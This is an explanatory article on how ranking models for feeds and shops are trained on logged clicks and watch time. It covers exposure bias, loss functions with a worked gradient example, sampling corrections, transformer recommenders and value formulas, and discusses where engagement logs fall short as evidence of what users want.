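# Training ranking models on logged user behaviour, and what the logs reveal about user preference

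## What is a ranking model trained on, and what is it meant to serve?

A ranking model scores items for a particular user so that a website or app can show them in order. Social media feeds, video apps, search engines and online shops depend on such models because each holds far more items than anyone could look through. Most ranking models in large services are now neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers set these values by supervised learning, in which they give the network past examples, each paired with its outcome (the label), and a training procedure gradually adjusts the values until the network's predictions are close to the labels. For a feed, each example is a user and an item, and the label is usually something the user did, such as clicking.

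The training examples come from the service's own records of earlier visits, which take little effort to collect. But what users did with the items they saw may be a poor guide to what they would do with other items. Even if a model predicts users' behaviour exactly, that behaviour may differ from what they want or from what is good for them.

### From a request to a row in the log

When someone opens a feed, the service has to pick a handful of items from millions almost at once. A model that ranks well is too slow to score every item, so services narrow the choice in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with two networks, one that generates candidates and another that ranks them, and calls this split a classic of information retrieval.

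The social network X (2026) has published the code behind its "For You" feed. The service first fetches the user's recent activity and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts, both recent ones by those accounts and ones from the rest of the network that a retrieval model matches to the user's history. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The service combines these probabilities into one score with a weighted sum. It lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and does a final check for spam, violence and deleted content.

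X gives no figures for how many posts remain after each step, but some are available for a short-video feed. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform whose feed has six stages. Retrieval selects 8,000 videos from roughly 100 million. The later stages cut these to 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and then the 6 sent to the user's phone.

Each showing of one item to one user, with its position and context, is an impression. The app then records engagement, meaning the user's actions on the item: clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares. Impressions and the engagement that followed them, or failed to follow, together make up the logged feedback. Here is an example row with invented values, using some of the fields in the RecFlow data:

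| User | Video | Time of request | Place in ranking | Shown | Length | Watched | Like | Follow | Comment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20718 | 5530194 | 20 Jan, 21:14 | 3 | 1 | 48 s | 48 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A log row can record that a user watched a whole video and pressed nothing, but it has no field for why they kept watching. A training procedure might use this row as a positive example of "watches to the end" and a negative example of "likes".

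### Why platforms use behaviour as the label

Researchers call records like this one implicit feedback, because the user produces them through ordinary use. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a survey answer. The distinction is not always clear. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists likes among the implicit signals, but also describes earlier work that treats them as explicit.

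Implicit feedback is more plentiful than explicit feedback. The RecFlow dataset contains 38.2 million impressions from about 42,000 users over 37 days, and it records a watch time for every impression. Labels are scarcer for actions that take more effort or commitment. About 23% of the impressions led to what the platform counts as a long view, about 4% led to a like, and less than 0.3% led the user to follow the video's author.

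Answers to questions are much rarer still. Li, He and their co-authors, who also work with Kuaishou data, report that the platform attaches a satisfaction questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 gets an answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found that answers were also rare on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built around its members' ratings. A homepage prompt asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and members left 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts unanswered.

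Survey questions also interrupt the people they are meant to help. Logging behaviour takes no extra effort from the user, and the data arrives within seconds, so a model can keep learning from it all day. Platforms would therefore have good practical reasons to train on clicks and watch time even if these were mediocre evidence of satisfaction. Some services now train on survey answers as well, although they receive few of them.

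### What a missing click can mean

Most of a log consists of actions the user did not take, which are harder to interpret than clicks. *BPR* (2012), the paper that introduced a widely used method for training on implicit feedback, gives the example of an online shop. The data show which products a customer has not bought, but do not distinguish those that hold no interest for the customer from those the customer might well buy later.

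An item may have no click because the user never saw it. In the RecFlow data, every video that failed to reach the screen has a 0 for likes, comments and other feedback, just like a video that the user saw and ignored. Only the separate "shown" field distinguishes the two cases. This field matters even for the six videos that the service delivers per request, because the feed shows one video at a time and users can leave before seeing all six. The dataset has 38.2 million impressions from 9.4 million requests, or about four videos seen per request.

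*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) puts the problem as a small equation. A user clicks only if the item gets exposure and is also relevant to that user, so

P(click) = P(exposure) × P(relevance)

Suppose a user has a 90% chance of noticing one item and a 10% chance of finding it relevant, while for a second item the chances are 10% and 90%. Both have a click probability of 9%, so they would look equally weak in the log, although users would usually click the second if they noticed it. The log records neither the chance of noticing an item nor the chance of finding it relevant. A "shown" field only partly helps, because a search result can be on the page without the user noticing it, and this happens more often to results lower down (position bias).

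A user may also see a good item and not need to open it. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a Pew Research Center study of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI-written summary at the top of the page, 8% of searches led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Pew observed searches as they occurred, so the kind of question that triggers a summary may explain part of the difference. But some users presumably found what they needed in the summary and left. If training counted every search without a click as a rejection of the results, the model would rank some good pages too low.

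### Responses the log does not contain

The row in the table exists because a particular system put that video third that evening. This system, including its rules and any built-in randomness, is the logging policy. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), a context is a user plus the circumstances of the visit, an action is the item the system selects, and a policy gives each possible action a probability in each context. A policy's value is its average reward, where the reward might be a click.

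A new ranking model is a new policy. Given the same users at the same moments, it would often choose different items, and the log has no reactions to those. A counterfactual response is what a user would have done with a different item, or with the same item in a different position. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes an advertising company that has many candidate policies and logs from its current one, but can try only a few candidates on live users. The company wants to pick the best candidate from the logs alone, so it must estimate how users would react to advertisements that the logging policy did not choose.

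In the RecFlow data, 82.2 million different videos appear at some stage of the selection, but only 8.8 million were shown to users in the sample. The other 89% have no user reactions for a model to learn from.

### Preference, benefit and two uses of "true preference"

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Stafford gives an example from music in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, where the taste a person claims to have is the stated preference and the record of what they play is the revealed one. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because people say they would pay for healthier food and then order the cheap burger.

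User benefit, meaning how much better off someone is for having used the service, is a separate quantity that nobody measures directly. In a laboratory experiment on redistribution and in surveys about consequential economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found that methods based on revealed preference mismeasure welfare, because what people prefer depends on the options in front of them. They also found that reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough to determine welfare. The research did not study feeds, but its findings are a reason not to treat survey answers as the correct measure of user benefit and clicks as an approximation of it.

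Recommender systems pose a further difficulty because they commonly guess a person's taste from other people who behave similarly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that two people may visit the same places and still weigh the burden of the journey against the enjoyment differently. A suggestion that suits one of them could then be a poor one for the other.

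The phrase "true preference" hides much of this, because two groups of researchers use it for different things. In the statistical literature it concerns completeness. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, start from the set S of all pairs of a user u and an item i, including those for which no rating exists. They define the true risk of a model f as its average error over all of these pairs:

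L_true = (1/|S|) × Σ ℓ(f(u,i), r(u,i))

Here r(u,i) is the rating the user gives or would give, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from it. Ordinary training can only average over the user-item pairs that have ratings. Kang and colleagues use "true preference" to mean the knowledge that would minimise the average over all pairs. For clicks, that amounts to a complete table of how each user would respond to every item if the service showed it. In this sense, a person who would click on any alarming headline has a true preference for alarming headlines.

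The welfare literature uses "preference" to mean what a person would endorse on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item, and a forward-looking self, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is a decision about whose judgement should count, and consumption data cannot settle it, however much is collected. They accept that consumption is sometimes a reliable guide, since the host could safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

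Authors easily shift from one sense to the other. Kang and colleagues, for instance, associate accuracy on randomly chosen items with users' long-term satisfaction, although their definition of true preference includes nothing about the long term. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) think the problem is general. In *Like It or Not*, they argue that researchers justify work on recommender systems on the grounds that it satisfies preferences, yet have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

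### Two gaps in one finished video

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks the reader to imagine a friend who is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the reader watches explainer videos and opens every headline about new treatments. Suppose the row in the table comes from one of those evenings and the 48-second video was about symptoms. Trattner notes that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and that watch time is not a reliable way to tell these reasons apart. A long stay on an item can also reflect confusion rather than interest, according to *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025).

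The user finished this video when it was shown in third place on a bad evening, but we can't tell from the log whether the same person would have finished a calmer one from a hospital, a comedy clip, or the same video a month later. These counterfactual questions are still about behaviour, so more behavioural data of the right kind would help answer them. For example, the service could show some users other videos at random and record what they do.

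Even a complete table of this user's reactions to every video the service holds would not show what the user wants or benefits from. The service could predict perfectly that the user would finish one illness video after another, but the data would not show whether the videos reassured the user or kept them awake at night. Showing videos at random does not help with this, because it only produces more watch times. Reactions can also understate a video's value, since a video may have been exactly what a worried person needed even if they did not press "like".

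In Trattner's story, the test results are reassuring and everyone stops worrying about the illness. The feed may keep showing videos about it, because the log still contains two weeks of such videos watched to the end.

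## How does a network learn to predict engagement?

Training uses billions of log rows to produce a function that takes a user, an item and the circumstances and returns a probability, such as 0.04 that the user will press "like". A loss function measures how far each prediction was from what happened, and training then changes every adjustable value in the network slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

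### From identifiers to a probability

The numbers in "user 20718" and "video 5530194" are only labels, so arithmetic on them would be meaningless. The network instead looks up each identifier in a table, which stores a short list of numbers for it called an embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Videos that the same sorts of people watch to the end receive similar adjustments, so their embeddings become more alike, even though the network is given no description of their content.

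Embeddings can account for most of a ranking model's adjustable values. Covington and Adams point out in their account of YouTube's 2016 system that embeddings for one million identifiers, with 32 numbers each, have seven times as many adjustable values as fully connected layers 2,048 units wide. They used a single table of video embeddings for several inputs, including the video to be scored and the last video the user watched. The table covered only the identifiers most common among clicked impressions, and all the others shared an embedding of zeros.

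The network can take quantities, such as the time since the user last watched something on the same topic, as numbers after rescaling. Covington and Adams converted each value to its rank among the training values, scaled from 0 to 1. They also fed in the square and square root of this scaled rank so that the network could easily represent curved relationships. Leaving out the squares and roots raised the loss by 0.2%.

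A user's history is harder to represent because some people have watched three videos and others thousands. The YouTube model averaged the embeddings of the videos in each user's history, which produces a list of numbers of the same length for everyone but loses the order in which the user watched the videos.

The network joins all these numbers into one long input and passes it through hidden layers. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without this rule, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could not represent the fact that a long video suits someone in the evening but not at breakfast. YouTube's ranking network had three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units.

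A final weighted sum gives a score s, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. A network that predicts several actions has a separate output for each, usually on top of shared hidden layers.

### The loss and the error signal

The usual loss for a yes-or-no action is the log loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 if the user took the action and y = 0 if not, it is

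L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the user clicked, the loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of a click. The loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

To reduce the loss, the training procedure needs to know how the loss changes when the score changes. The chain rule of calculus splits this into two parts. The loss changes with the probability at a rate of (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the probability changes with the score at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplied together, they leave

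∂L/∂s = p − y

This difference, the prediction minus the outcome, is the error signal from which all the adjustments follow. Take a network with one hidden layer, where x is the input, W the hidden weights, v the output weights and h the outputs of the hidden units. Write a_j = 1 if hidden unit j had a positive sum and a_j = 0 if not. Then

- for an output weight, ∂L/∂v_j = (p − y) h_j
- for a hidden weight, ∂L/∂W_ji = (p − y) v_j a_j x_i
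- for an input number, ∂L/∂x_i = (p − y) Σ_j v_j a_j W_ji

Each of these gradients is the error multiplied by how strongly the score depends on the corresponding value. Backpropagation computes them from the output backwards, reusing each layer's result for the layer below. Because the input includes embeddings, the last formula also gives the gradients for updating the embedding table. Each row produces gradients only for the embeddings the network looked up for it, so a video that appears in no row keeps its random starting numbers.

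### One update by hand

Let the input be an embedding of two numbers, x = (1, 0.5). There are two hidden units, with weights (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.8), and the output weights are (0.6, −0.5). There are no added constants, and the user clicked, so y = 1. The forward calculation is

- first hidden unit: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5
- second hidden unit: −0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1
- score: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25
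- probability: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.562

The error is 0.562 − 1 = −0.438. Multiplying it by the hidden outputs gives the gradients for the output weights. Multiplying it by the output weights gives −0.438 × 0.6 = −0.263 at the first hidden unit and −0.438 × (−0.5) = 0.219 at the second. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the gradients for the hidden weights. For the first number in the embedding, the gradient is −0.263 × 0.4 + 0.219 × (−0.3) = −0.171. The update subtracts each gradient times the learning rate, 0.1.

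| Values | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (0.6, −0.5) | (−0.219, −0.044) | (0.622, −0.496) |
| Weights of first hidden unit | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.263, −0.131) | (0.426, 0.213) |
| Weights of second hidden unit | (−0.3, 0.8) | (0.219, 0.109) | (−0.322, 0.789) |
| Input embedding | (1, 0.5) | (−0.171, 0.123) | (1.017, 0.488) |

With the new values, the hidden units output 0.538 and 0.057, the score is 0.306 and the probability is 0.576. The second hidden unit lowered the predicted probability of a click, so the update reduced its output. If the user had not clicked, the error would have been +0.562 and every value would have moved the other way, by a somewhat larger amount.

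In practice, training combines the gradients from many examples before each update to the network's weights. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use batches of 1,024 examples in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*.

### Scoring one item, a pair or a whole list

The log loss above is pointwise, because it is calculated for one impression at a time. But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so training on comparisons may seem more natural.

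The best-known pairwise loss is Bayesian Personalized Ranking, from the paper *BPR*. It takes an item i that the user has clicked or bought and an item j that the user has not, and penalises the network unless i scores well above j:

L = −ln σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The full method also penalises large parameter values. *BPR* makes a neat argument against the practice of giving every item without a click the label 0. Those items are the very ones that the system will later have to rank, so a model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would predict 0 for all of them. But the objection has much less force against a feed that trains only on impressions, since it gives no label at all to items it never showed.

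A listwise loss compares all the items on a list at once. A common form divides a total probability of 1 among the items and penalises a low share for the one the user clicked:

L = −Σ_i y_i ln(e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j))

YouTube's candidate network produced probabilities of this form, with a million videos as the list.

Suppose a user clicked item A, which had a score of 0.25, but not items B and C, which had scores of 0.40 and −0.10. The table shows the error signal for each item's score, where a negative number means that training raises the score. The pairwise row adds the error signals from the pairs A–B and A–C.

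| Loss | A (clicked) | B | C | Treatment of the unclicked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | −0.438 | 0.599 | 0.475 | Each is an impression without a click |
| Pairwise | −0.951 | 0.537 | 0.413 | The user prefers A to each of them |
| Listwise | −0.651 | 0.405 | 0.246 | A was the best choice on the whole list |

If the user never scrolled as far as B, training with a pairwise or listwise loss infers a preference from a comparison the user did not make. BPR assumes more broadly that people prefer what they have used to everything they have not, including items they have never come across. The pointwise label for B still correctly records what happened, but the low probability the network learns from it may have nothing to do with B's merits.

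In the pairwise and listwise rows, the signals add up to zero. These losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged, and the scores can't serve directly as probabilities. This is a serious drawback for a service that combines several predictions into one score. It also matters for advertising. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, where the predicted probabilities help to set auction prices as well as the order of the advertisements. The researchers train the model with a weighted sum of log losses, one for each action.

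### Rare clicks and discarded rows

Most impressions lead to no engagement. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) describes a company's click data with more than 300 billion rows and about 80 unclicked rows for every clicked one. Storing and processing them all is expensive, and the network learns little from each additional unclicked row. Companies therefore discard many of the unclicked rows. The researchers threw out 80% of theirs at random before their experiments. LinkedIn keeps each unclicked impression with probability 0.1.

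This negative sampling makes clicks look more common than they are. If there are 80 non-clicks for each click, the click rate is 1 in 81, or 1.2%. After discarding nine tenths of the non-clicks there are 8 left for each click, and a network that fits the remaining rows will predict 11.1%. The sampling has multiplied the odds of a click by ten, so the correction divides them by ten again. If w is the fraction of negatives kept and p′ is the network's prediction, the corrected probability is

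p = p′ / (p′ + (1 − p′)/w)

With p′ = 0.111 and w = 0.1, this gives back 0.012. Adding ln w, here −2.3, to the score before applying the sigmoid is equivalent. This shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not change a ranking based on that prediction alone, but omitting it would make the prediction incomparable with one from data sampled at another rate.

Negatives can also be kept with a probability that depends on their features, which requires the correction to use a different w for each row. At moderate sampling rates, this worked clearly better than discarding negatives at random, but the advantage faded when extremely few were kept.

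A network is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the impressions for which it predicts a 10% chance of a click lead to one. Sampling can upset calibration, and so can ranking, because the items with the highest predictions tend to be ones that the network has overestimated. *Calibration Matters* (2022) studies this effect, known as maximisation bias, in advertising. In one of its experiments on public click data, the calibration error was 3.5% with no adjustment. Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve from raw predictions to outcomes, reduced it to 1.8%, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls, reduced it to 1.9%. Adding a correction for maximisation bias to either method reduced the error to about 1%.

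### Predicting watch time

Ranking videos by click rate favours misleading thumbnails, and "Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" reports that it often promoted videos that users did not finish. YouTube wanted to rank by expected watch time instead, and it was able to keep the log loss by weighting the impressions. Each clicked impression counted in the loss as many times as the number of seconds the user watched, and each unclicked impression counted once.

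Suppose 1,000 impressions of similar videos produce 20 clicks, with an average of 100 seconds watched after each click. The positives have a total weight of 2,000 and the negatives a total weight of 980, so the network learns odds of 2,000/980, or 2.04. The true average watch time is 2,000/1,000, or 2.00 seconds per impression. In general, the learned odds are E[T]/(1 − P), where E[T] is the expected watch time per impression and P is the click probability, so they are close to E[T] when clicks are rare. At serving time the network outputs the odds, e^s, instead of the sigmoid. When Covington and Adams went back to equal weights, their error measure, which is based on mispredicted watch time, rose by 4.1%.

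The approximation fails when P is large. If users watched half of the 1,000 videos for 20 seconds each, the odds would be 10,000/500 = 20, twice the true average of 10 seconds per video. P could easily be this large in a feed that starts each video automatically.

Other services predict time directly. In a test described in Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, the streaming service Tubi replaced weighted log loss with Tweedie regression, which suits data with many exact zeros and a few very large values. Watch time rose by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, but a simpler conversion measure fell slightly. Services also commonly convert time into yes-or-no labels. LinkedIn predicts whether a member will stay on a post longer than a threshold that varies by post type. According to *RankMixer* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app, has one label for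 finishing a video and another for swiping on quickly.

### Late labels and daily retraining

A like reaches the log within seconds, but a purchase may take much longer. In the system described in *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022), reports of conversions, such as purchases, can arrive up to 30 days after the event. Waiting for every label keeps the model a month out of date, but if engineers do not wait, many rows will have the label 0 only because the outcome has not been reported yet.

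One solution is to enter every impression as a negative immediately and to add a separate positive row whenever a conversion arrives. Of 100 impressions, suppose that 5 eventually lead to a purchase. The training data then contain 100 negatives and 5 positives, and the network learns a rate of 5/105, or 4.8%. Since every impression appears once among the negatives, the odds in these data equal the true rate:

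p = p′ / (1 − p′)

which gives back 5%. The native advertising system uses the same formula with an extra factor, because it also keeps only about one impression in 100. Its designers call the result a rough approximation that is accurate only on average. X's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* describes tests of five loss functions for this problem, some of which reweight the false negatives during training instead of correcting the prediction afterwards.

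Most services retrain continually because new items keep appearing. LinkedIn updates its feed model every day. The network still receives each member's history as input, but only the newest interactions count in the loss. Very active members dominate a single day's data, but Hertel and colleagues say they have seen no evidence so far that this harms predictions for everyone else. YouTube trained its candidate network on a fixed number of examples per user so that a small group of heavy viewers could not dominate.

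Training data can also contain information that will be missing when the model is in use. LinkedIn found that members who lingered on the first post of a visit were more likely to linger on the others. The network could use this pattern during training, because the history included the member's reactions to earlier posts in the same visit, but those reactions don't exist yet when the feed ranks the posts. Shuffling the posts within each visit solved the problem. YouTube had earlier faced a similar one. If a network is trained to predict a random video hidden from a user's history, later episodes of a series can reveal the hidden one. Covington and Adams therefore trained their network to predict the next video, using only what came before it.

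### From averaged histories to transformers

Before neural networks became standard, large services predicted clicks with simpler models. Facebook's system in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) combined decision trees with logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a single weighted sum. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3%.

Two systems from 2016 helped to establish the neural approach. Covington and Adams reported dramatic improvements from deep learning at YouTube. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes two models trained together for Google Play, an app shop with over a billion active users. The wide part was a linear model with inputs for particular combinations, such as having one game and looking at another, so it could memorise which apps go together. The deep part used embeddings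 and hidden layers, which can make reasonable predictions for combinations that never appeared in the log. But embeddings can over-generalise and recommend less relevant apps to people with unusual tastes. The joint model led to more app installations than either part alone.

Facebook's *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019) gave its name to a design that many companies then used. The design uses embeddings for identifiers and a small network for quantities, then explicitly combines their outputs. These models depend on hundreds of hand-made inputs, such as how often a user has watched a particular channel.

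Since 2024 several large services have moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and train them on the raw sequence of a user's actions. The central operation is self-attention. For each event in the history, the network computes a weighted mix of the other events up to that point. The weights depend on the content of the events, so a search for running shoes last March can get a large weight when the network is scoring a pair of trainers and almost none when it is scoring a cookery video. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, credit HSTU, a 2024 design from Meta, as the first transformer-like recommender shown to improve steadily in accuracy with more computation.

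LinkedIn's model, for example, is a transformer whose input is a sequence of up to 1,000 of a member's past impressions. Each impression is represented by a vector for the post followed by a vector for what the member did with it. The model predicts the actions at every position from what came before, so one member's history provides up to 1,000 training examples in a single pass. To rank a feed, the service appends about 500 candidate posts to the history and scores them all at once. Each candidate's score depends on the history but not on the other candidates.

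The raw history made about 80% of the old model's inputs unnecessary. It could not replace measures of a post's popularity with other members, because a single member's history does not contain them. It is also of little use for new members. An embedding of the member's profile, produced by a small language model, improved accuracy by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten past actions.

Before building this system, the LinkedIn team described each post to a language model in words, asked it whether the member would click on the post, and used its score for "Yes" as the prediction. Each post took hundreds of tokens (the units of text the model processes) instead of two. The model also made poor use of numbers such as like counts and could not easily represent how close two members were. This approach never beat the existing ranker in live use.

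Self-attention takes a lot of computation on long histories, because the number of pairs of events grows with the square of the length. Ding and colleagues let each event attend only to a local window and a fixed global one, so that computation grows in proportion to the length, and run 18 attention layers over 16,000 past actions. Xiong and colleagues do most of the computation outside the request. A large model summarises a user's history after important events and stores the result, and a light model combines this summary with recent activity when the user opens the app. The large model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the sequence as the light one, and about half of any improvement in it carries over to the final ranking.

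Zhu and colleagues argue that attention suits language, where all words share one space of meanings, better than it suits ranking data, which mixes user IDs, video IDs and statistics. Their network for Douyin instead exchanges information between groups of inputs by rearranging them in a fixed way, with no learned weights. This runs so efficiently on graphics processors that the share of the hardware's theoretical capacity in use rose from 4.5% to 45%, which let them enlarge the model about a hundredfold with roughly the same response time. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 7 billion parameters (adjustable values) in live use and 15 billion in offline experiments.

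| Source | Service | Model | Gains in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Douyin feed | 1 billion parameters outside the embeddings | Active days +0.3%, time in app +1.08% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ByteDance shopping, advertising and live streaming | Up to 7 billion parameters | Orders +1.66%, live-streaming revenue +1.4% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Advertisements on Facebook Feed and Reels | Stored summary of long histories | Conversions +4.3% |
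| Hertel and colleagues | LinkedIn feed | 1,000 past impressions | Time spent +2.10%, likes, comments and reshares +3.52% |
| Ding and colleagues | Meta, large-scale service | 16,000 past actions | Consumption and engagement +4% to +8% |

Each company compared its new model with its own previous one, so the rows do not show which design is best. LinkedIn's gains were largest among its most active members, and new members showed no significant change.

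### How accuracy grows with size

Researchers describe these improvements with scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. One formula for the loss, which Landy, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling*, cite from earlier work, is

L(x) = αx^(−β) + γ

where x is the amount of the resource and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards γ, a floor that no further amount of that resource would get below.

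Over the range companies have tested, the gains often look linear when plotted against the logarithm of computation. At LinkedIn, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the AUC by about 0.0093. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *HeMix* (2026) reports that using 15 times as many parameters raised relative AUC for clicks by about 0.70 percentage points. In *TGR* (2026), extending the history from 500 to 2,000 events raised the AUC from 77.72% to 78.17%.

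These gains are small for such large increases in cost, but at this scale they can pay for themselves. Zhu and colleagues treat a rise of 0.0001 in AUC as significant. Xiong and colleagues measure normalised entropy, which is the model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the average rate, and say that a 0.02% reduction is enough to affect revenue measurably. Landy and colleagues report 34 rounds of improvement to Meta's advertising models, chosen with the help of fitted scaling curves. The rounds reduced normalised entropy by 0.66% on average and produced a cumulative gain of 0.36% in the main live measure.

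The gains depend on more than size. Longer histories helped most consistently at LinkedIn, and Hertel and colleagues explain that they bring new information and more training examples, whereas extra layers only add capacity. In *LazFormer* (2026), performance also improved steadily as histories grew from 512 to 9,216 events. Xiong and colleagues found that extra layers helped little until each layer was at least about 256 numbers wide, and that deeper and longer models helped only when they also had descriptions of the items' content. According to *From Language to Behavior* (2026), sequence models copied from language modelling reach diminishing returns early because behaviour data are noisy and the actions that matter are rare. The paper's own design, built for recommendation, kept improving for longer.

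### What the trained network estimates

Suppose that the log contains many rows with identical inputs and that a fraction q of them led to a like. If the network predicts p for all of them, the average loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q. The best possible prediction is therefore the frequency with which users took the action in those circumstances. Real rows are almost never identical, so the network has to borrow from similar ones through its embeddings and weights, and more data and better designs make the borrowing more accurate. They do not change what it is estimating, which is

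P(action | user, item, context, the logging policy showed the item)

The last condition is easy to forget because every row of the training data satisfies it. Suppose a service has shown a long cookery video only to people who had just searched for a recipe, and 60% of them finished it. If the new network doesn't receive searches as input, it will associate the high rate with the video and whatever else those viewers had in common. Its prediction of 60% is accurate for the logged impressions, but the new ranking model may then show the video to similar people who were not looking for a recipe, and far fewer of them may finish it.

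## How do predictions become a ranked list?

For each candidate post or video, the network estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. To put the candidates in a single order, the service has to decide how much each prediction should count.

### One network, many predictions

Engineers call a network with several outputs on top of shared hidden layers a multi-task model. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the separate actions:

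L = Σ_k λ_k L_k

Here L_k is the log loss for action k, and λ_k sets how much that action matters during training. If v_kj is the weight from shared hidden unit j to the output for action k, the error signal that reaches the unit is

∂L/∂h_j = Σ_k λ_k (p_k − y_k) v_kj

Suppose the network had predicted 0.60 for finishing and 0.05 for a like for the user who watched the 48-second video to the end and pressed nothing. The errors are −0.40 and +0.05. If every λ and v is 1, they add up to −0.35. The update therefore raises the unit's output for similar inputs, almost entirely because the user finished the video.

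Sharing layers can help most with rare actions, such as reports. A network trained only on reports would have few positive examples to learn from, but in a shared network the report output can also use embeddings learned from likes and watch times. The shared layers may fit common actions at the expense of rare ones, though engineers can limit this by adjusting λ.

People also choose which actions to predict. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026) lists ten significant predictions used for that video feed. Seven are about opening reels or continuing to watch, such as how likely the user is to move on to the next reel. One is about likes, and the other two are about hiding a reel and asking to see fewer like it.

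X's network is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model whose code xAI had already released. A copy of the repository that X updated in May 2026 lists the fifteen actions the network predicts. Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, viewing a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four count against it: marking it "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting.

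Like LinkedIn's model, X's network scores each candidate independently of the others. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the batch, so the service can store and reuse it. But the scores don't account for repetition, such as the top five posts all making the same joke, so later steps have to handle it.

### The value formula

The rule that turns the predictions into one ranking score is the value formula, usually a weighted sum:

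score = Σ_k w_k × P(action k)

The weights w are separate from the λs, which affect what the network learns, so changing a w reorders the feed immediately without retraining.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a report has a weight of −100. The table gives the scores of two posts when a reply has a weight of 10 and when it has a weight of 5.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 5 |
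|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13 | 0.10 + 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.105 |

Post A ranks above post B with the higher reply weight and below it with the lower one, even though the predictions are the same. The two posts tie at a weight of about 8.7. The log cannot show whether the weight should be above or below 8.7, because it records how often people reply and not how much a reply is worth.

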